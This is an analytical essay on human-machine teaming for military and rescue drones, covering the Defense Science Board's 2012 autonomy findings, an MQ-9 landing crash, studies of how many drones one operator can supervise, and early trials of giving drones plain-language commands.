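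According to Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A Accident Investigation Report Released*, the investigation blamed the pilot for not following the checklist and for responding slowly. That blame is fair, but the design made the mistake easy to miss because the throttle could sit at idle while the engine ran at full power. A warning before the handover might have prevented the crash. The task force had listed failures "attributed to human error" among the signs of badly divided responsibility.

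Accident rates do not show whether automatic landing made the Reaper safer overall. The Reaper had its lowest rate of Class A mishaps, the most serious category, in fiscal 2017, before its first automatic landing. It had four in 292,000 flying hours, according to Air Force Times' *Number of Air Force drone-related mishaps has remained steady since 2011* (2018), which is about 1.4 per 100,000 hours. In fiscal 2023 the rate for all Air Force unmanned aircraft was 2.91, the highest since 2016, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force's costliest accidents, maintainer injuries rose in 2023* (2024). The second figure covers more types of aircraft, and both include accidents unrelated to takeoff or landing. For example, one Reaper lost in 2023 had an engine failure.

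The effect on costs is also unclear. The Air Force's accounts of the new system describe savings in people and equipment sent abroad but don't give operating costs before and after the change, so the 30% estimate remains untested.

### What teamwork requires of a machine

The Defense Science Board task force used "teammate" in a fairly technical sense, with three requirements drawn from research into how people work together. The operator must be able to predict what the machine will do and when. The operator must also be able to redirect it by setting goals and changing them when something unexpected happens. Finally, the two need common ground, which means working from the same goals and information. The task force considered all three unsolved research problems.

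The 2024 crash involved a failure of common ground. The throttle position did not match the engine's actual power, and the sensor operator mistook the loss of thrust for a mechanical fault. The crew could redirect the aircraft at any time, but did not understand its condition well enough to do so correctly.

How closely the person and machine must work together depends on the mission. In what the task force called *remote presence*, a person sees and acts through the vehicle in real time, as a bomb-disposal technician does with a robot. People stay involved partly because they may notice things that no programmer anticipated. The machine can help by taking over the distracting work of steering and by making up for the operator's limited view. *Taskable agents*, which are vehicles that people send to carry out a whole mission, need less continuous contact. But their supervisors still have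 to give clear instructions, confirm that the machine has received them completely, and interpret what it brings back.

The task force criticized developers for treating remote control as something to tolerate until full autonomy arrived. Murphy's *Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems and HADR* later gave an example from the 2021 collapse of an apartment building in Surfside, Florida. Rescue teams made about 600 drone flights for four purposes. Flights for three of those purposes used remote presence. Only the mapping flights were autonomous, and people still had to process the mapping data by hand.

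The teams passed over a drone with more advanced obstacle avoidance and chose models that were reliable and easy to carry, operate and recharge. "Flying was the easy part," Murphy wrote; processing and sharing the data quickly was hard. The Predator's analysts had faced much the same problem, though a rescue site is very different from a battlefield.

### Testing workload and trust

Military testers traditionally run a scripted scenario, measure the response and compare it with a specification. The Defense Science Board task force argued that this would not work well for autonomous systems, which may reach the same goal in different ways. Safety officers on test ranges often stopped a test when a vehicle left its planned path, and sometimes destroyed the vehicle. The task force wanted testers to judge whether the human and machine could complete a mission as a team. It called the ability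 to measure the team's mental workload and efficiency "critical in operational testing".

The report also recommended starting this work early. Before the software was ready, a person could play the part of the machine while future operators practiced with it. The operators could then say what information they needed and how they wanted to give instructions while the design was still easy to change.

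The tests were also to cover trust. Operators who trust a machine too little leave useful functions switched off, and those who trust it too much miss its failures. Trust should match the machine's actual reliability. The task force recognized both dangers, but it also recommended training that would "explicitly build trust". Such training is safe only if testing has first shown that the system is reliable enough to justify that trust. The task force set no limit on acceptable workload and endorsed no particular way to measure trust, so a program could claim to follow its advice after very little testing.

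### What the Pentagon adopted

The task force's language spread quickly. *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015), which presented the Pentagon's research plan for autonomy, began with the 2012 definition and three-part framework. The plan included research on "calibrated trust", shared understanding between people and machines, and smooth handovers between them. It covered $149 million of research in the fiscal 2015 budget request.

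The older way of thinking continued alongside the emphasis on teamwork. Bornstein listed "manpower efficiencies" first among the reasons for the research, and the plan called for systems that could adjust their "level of authority". An adjustable level is more flexible than a fixed level for a whole vehicle, and closer to what Endsley and Kaber had studied. In the same year, Husar and Stracener (2015) wrote that methods for assessing autonomy were still inconsistent across the department, and offered a contribution to the framework.

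The Defense Science Board returned to the subject more broadly in its *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016). Llorens, in *Defense Science Board Summer Study on Autonomy*, wrote that the study found potential dangers as well as large benefits, including faster and better decisions, new missions and fewer people in harm's way. The Board also discussed trust at length, and treated machines that were hard for people to predict or direct as a barrier to it.

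The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, published *Human-AI Teaming* in 2022 at the request of the Air Force Research Laboratory. Endsley chaired the committee, which set out a long research agenda on trust, training and how people keep track of what an AI system is doing, and kept levels of automation as a subject for study. The agenda suggests that researchers had not yet solved the teamwork problems the task force identified ten years earlier.

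In her briefing after the Surfside collapse, Murphy called the framework a "good start" and said human-AI teaming was really about "joint activity". She named no defense program that had used the framework to design a system.

The Defense Department has also expanded its formal rules on human-systems integration. In April 2022 it issued Instruction 5000.95, which is devoted to the subject and covers staffing, training, human factors engineering and other areas. But requiring a plan evidently does not guarantee a good design, since the department's 2008 acquisition rules already required program managers to plan for human-systems integration, and four years later the task force still found many poorly designed systems.

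Automatic landing is a real design change that the task force had recommended, but the task force's influence on the decision is hard to establish. The Air Force promoted the system mainly as a way to operate from more airfields with fewer people and less equipment on the ground, which would make targets harder for an enemy to find. Reducing the mental load on crews was not the main reason it gave.

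## Can one operator safely supervise several aircraft?

One operator can supervise several aircraft while all are working normally and little is happening. There is much less evidence about what happens when one fails. The Defense Science Board task force was confident about quiet, normal operation but worried about failures, and it discussed the two in different parts of its 2012 report.

The task force wrote in its acquisition chapter that autonomy "will enable a single operator to manage multiple vehicles". Computers would handle takeoff, landing and navigation and help keep track of the surroundings, while a person supervised and made critical decisions such as releasing weapons. In the technology chapter, the task force proposed having one part-time operator for several small drones.

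Yet in the same technology chapter, the task force wrote that the human-to-robot ratio, the number of people needed to operate one unmanned vehicle, was still above one. Most systems seemed to need at least two people per vehicle, one to operate it and another to watch the incoming data or protect the operator. A program at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, had shown one person controlling four unmanned combat aircraft in normal conditions, but the task force noted that such programs had not explored serious vehicle failures or sudden changes in the situation.

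### Taking over a failing aircraft

The *out-of-the-loop problem* is the difficulty of suddenly taking control after attending to something else. The task force relied here on Kaber and Endsley's *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (1997). People who only watch a machine tend to miss changes, trust it too much, lose track of what it is doing and forget how to do the job by hand. One of the paper's examples was a Boeing 747 whose autopilot masked the effects of a failing engine until it could no longer compensate. The aircraft fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered, just above the Pacific.

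Kaber and Endsley's 1997 evidence appears to come from the experiment they reported more fully in 1999, so the two papers should count as one piece of evidence. The 1997 paper gave a more specific reason why people had trouble recovering when the automation failed. In the experiment, 30 students had to remove colored boxes from a screen. They recovered more slowly from a failure, and then got less done, if they had been lining up targets in advance for the computer to process. Kaber and Endsley thought that students lining up targets had been concentrating on future tasks and ignoring the current state of the system. The result is relevant because a person supervising several drones also spends much of the time planning ahead, although removing boxes from a screen is very different from supervising aircraft.

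The students understood the state of the task better when the computer chose the strategy or helped to choose it, probably because they had more time to look at the screen.

Kaber and Endsley recommended intermediate levels of automation, which keep the person involved. This is sensible for one machine, but an operator who is more involved with each aircraft can supervise fewer of them.

The Defense Science Board task force also rejected the popular argument that because one air traffic controller can safely manage many aircraft, one operator could manage many drones if they were autonomous enough. It called this a fallacy because every crewed aircraft has its own pilot, who flies it if an engine fails. When a drone is damaged, the operator has to switch from watching dots on a screen to flying that drone, possibly without knowing what is wrong with it, while the others still need supervision.

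The task force took this argument from Robin Murphy's earlier work with J. L. Burke. Murphy and Burke looked for a safe ratio by examining what each team member needed to see, and therefore which jobs one person could combine. A controller's job and a pilot's job are hard to combine in an emergency because the controller needs a broad view of the airspace and the pilot needs a close view of one aircraft.

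The fallacy matters less if the aircraft can handle its own emergencies. The task force listed automatic return to base after a lost link as a proven capability, and a drone that does this reliably doesn't need an operator to take over immediately. But other failures leave very little time to respond. The crew in the 2024 Reaper crash responded too late even though they had only one aircraft to supervise.

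### Do mission phases resolve the contradiction?

The Defense Science Board task force suggested a way to reconcile its two positions in the report's executive summary. It wrote that current technology should let one person operate several vehicles for many types of missions, "or at least significant phases of missions". On this reading, an operator could watch four aircraft as they flew to their destinations and, when one began tracking a target, hand the other three to other people.

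This works for changes that planners can foresee, but less well for failures, which can happen in any phase, including quiet ones. A colleague who takes over an aircraft at short notice also starts with little knowledge of its current situation.

Average workload can be misleading. Suppose that each of four aircraft needs an operator's full attention 10% of the time, at random moments. The operator would have plenty of spare time on average, but two or more aircraft would need full attention at the same time about 5% of the time, or roughly 75 minutes a day on continuous patrols. Bad weather or a satellite failure could affect all four at once and increase the overlap. The Air Force would therefore need spare crews, and paying for them would use up some of the savings.

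### How many people would it save?

Having each crew supervise several aircraft would eliminate only a small share of the staff. Flight crews made up less than 15% of the roughly 170 people needed for a Predator patrol, or at most 25. If each crew flew two patrols at once, the Air Force would save fewer than 13 people per patrol, under 8% of the total. With four patrols per crew, it would save at most about 19 people, or 11%. The savings would stay below 15% however many aircraft each crew controlled, because the maintainers and analysts would have just as much work.

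However, pilots were in especially short supply. If each of the 10 US-based pilots in Harrison's count flew for two patrols and the sensor operators continued as before, the Air Force would need five fewer pilots per patrol. That is less than 3% of the staff, but across 60 patrols it comes to 300 pilots, more than the Air Force's shortage of 260 in August 2015. So the best staffing argument for multi-aircraft control was that it could relieve the pilot shortage, even though it was unlikely to make the whole workforce much smaller.

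### Experiments with several vehicles

*Fan-out* is the number of robots one person can handle. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026), a paper on directing groups of drones, explains that this limit depends on how long a robot can be left alone compared with how long it takes to attend to. If a drone can run for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, an operator could in theory manage ten of them. In practice, the number varies so much with the task, the controls and the robots' behavior that a universal limit is impractical, according to Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*.

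Too little work can also be a problem. *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (Hart, 2010), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), describes an experiment in which 30 people each spent four hours supervising three simulated aircraft, one of them armed, and a simulated boat. An automated planner scheduled the work, and the participants identified targets, approved weapon launches and reviewed new schedules.

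Hart deliberately made the experiment dull. A vehicle took almost an hour to cross the map, there were only four targets to find, and the planner prompted a review every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. The tasks were designed to keep participants busy for just 5% to 15% of the time, but participants found extra things to do and were busy for much longer.

*Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Mastracchio, Cummings and colleagues, 2013) appears to report the same experiment. Participants were distracted for almost half the time and concentrated less well as the four hours went on. But four of the top five performers were distracted for more than a third of the session, and the second-best scored only 1% below the best by periodically returning to the task. Hart still found that people who paid more focused attention tended to perform better, so good operators managed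 their distraction but probably didn't benefit from it.

These results matter for the Predator because, according to MIT News, its operators spent most of their shifts of up to 12 hours watching and waiting. A second aircraft might even help a bored operator. An earlier study with the same simulator tested busier conditions, with 33 participants in ten-minute sessions. Those who followed the planner's prompts performed better than those who set their own pace. When the prompts came only every two minutes, the participants who followed them reviewed the schedule more often than they were prompted to. Hart took this as a sign that people have trouble keeping their workload low. But neither study's main tasks included flying a failing vehicle by hand, so neither tested the danger that most worried the task force.

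At the other extreme, one person has supervised 100 robots of different kinds in field studies for DARPA's OFFSET program, which planned for teams of up to 250 air and ground robots. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating critical operations, reports that the operator's measured workload repeatedly crossed the threshold for overload. By 2012 another DARPA program had already shown 100 small ground robots working together, so coordinating that many machines was not the only obstacle. The OFFSET result shows that one person can supervise a very large team for a while, but it is poor support for making this routine.

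Hunt and colleagues examined how changing the number of drones affects an observer's accuracy and workload. They showed 34 online volunteers seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone disappeared in each clip, and the volunteers had to report its color and rate their workload from 1 to 7. Adding two or four drones between clips made little difference to accuracy and generally did not raise workload above its usual level for the larger group. Removing two tended to leave workload higher than usual for the smaller group, as if the effort of the previous clip had carried over. Accuracy fell after a jump of eight drones.

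This is a reason to hand over aircraft gradually where possible. But it is weak evidence about real operations because the volunteers did not control anything and, as Hunt and colleagues acknowledged, software could do most of this monitoring.

Better controls can reduce workload, but the gains vary. Several trials used the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate a task's mental, physical and time demands, along with their performance, effort and frustration. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026), people steered a swarm through a helper robot, much as a shepherd uses a dog. They rated their workload at 9.66 on a 21-point scale, about 19% lower than the 11.87 they reported with remote control. They still had to watch the swarm's shape and time their commands.

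*HORUS* (2025) found that overall workload was almost the same with a mixed-reality display for managing teams of ground robots (2.43 out of 5) as with remote control (2.48). Average frustration was lower with the display, but mental demand was higher. People using the display tended to send robots to different areas, while those using remote control often worked with one robot at a time. The display users were doing more with the team for about the same effort, which may be a better result than the overall score suggests.

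Civil aviation has not settled on a number either. *GURU* notes that US rules bar a person from flying more than one small drone at a time without a waiver. A NASA-funded working group that met in July 2025 set out to find the smallest number of people who could safely oversee a growing number of autonomous aircraft. Samantha Emerson, who leads the work at the research company Aptima, told Urban Air Mobility News that the ideal ratio was "more complex than simply the number of unmanned aircraft". The Defense Science Board task force had similarly written in 2012 that the ratio depended on the mission, the interface, the robot's reliability and the consequences of failure.

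### From Predators to uncrewed wingmen

The Air Force tried multi-aircraft control with the Predator in the 2000s. It acquired a ground station from which one pilot could control up to four aircraft, each with its own sensor operator. This did not become the usual way to staff a patrol, and in Harrison's 2021 account each aircraft still had its own pilot.

The missions probably limited how often one pilot could supervise several aircraft. A pilot could watch several Predators circling over quiet areas, but an aircraft following a suspect or preparing to strike needed a pilot's full attention, and commanders increasingly wanted the aircraft for this work. Each aircraft also kept its own sensor operator, so the arrangement saved only pilots.

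DARPA later tested a different approach, in which the aircraft cooperated. In its CODE program, one mission commander supervised several aircraft, including in trials without communications or GPS, according to *GURU*. The commander gave the group a task and did not have to fly each aircraft. An operator who has lost contact cannot take over, so aircraft in such a group must be able to handle many problems themselves.

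The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft rely on a similar division of work. These are uncrewed jets meant to fly with crewed fighters, whose pilots would direct them. In 2023 Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said planners were assuming two for each advanced fighter. They used that figure to estimate how many to buy, and it was not a measured limit on what pilots could handle. The first two prototypes, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, began flying in August and October 2025.

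Also in October 2025, an F-22 pilot used a tablet in the cockpit to direct an MQ-20, an older uncrewed jet from General Atomics. The flight showed that a fighter pilot could send commands to another aircraft. It involved only one drone, so it did not test how the pilot's workload would grow with a second or third, nor did it test what would happen in combat.

A fighter pilot has less attention to spare than a Predator pilot on the ground because they also have to fly the fighter. But they aren't expected to fly a damaged drone by hand, and no one on board dies if a drone is lost. That makes the out-of-the-loop problem less severe for the drone, although the pilot still has to notice if it stops doing its part of the mission. A fighter pilot may well be able to manage two drones, but the public flight demonstrations are not enough to show this.

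### Giving orders in plain language

In 2012 the Defense Science Board task force knew of no unmanned system that accepted instructions in natural language. Speech software could handle only a limited vocabulary and simple commands. The task force thought ordinary screens and menus often worked better because human language is ambiguous. But it also thought speech would help soldiers who needed to keep their hands free and their eyes on their surroundings.

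Language models have since made such instructions practical, and at least one small trial has measured a large drop in workload. In *DiffusionCinema* (2026), ten people filmed with a drone using either a text-based system or an ordinary remote control. Their average workload score was 58.1 with the remote control and 21.6 with the text-based system, and frustration fell from 54.5 to 14.0. Because the comparison was with flying by hand, much of the benefit may have come from automating the flight rather than from using text. A fairer test of language would compare it with a map or menu that controlled the same automation.

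There is less evidence about military supervision. *Chat with UAV* (2025) reports that 60 people with experience in drones or robotics preferred its language-model system to two alternatives, but they judged recorded clips and did not operate the drones. The system also responded more slowly than manual control, especially in complex tasks with many steps. Such a delay might not matter when an operator assigns a search area, but it could matter a great deal when an aircraft is about to crash.

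In *UAV-SwarmAgent*, a single instruction could send several drones on a reconnaissance mission. The researchers ran 255 simulated missions and tested teams of one to five drones to see how team size affected mission time. They had no human participants, so they could not measure workload. Typing one instruction for five drones is plainly quicker than setting a route for each, but the operator still has to check that the software interpreted the instruction correctly and notice if a drone goes wrong.
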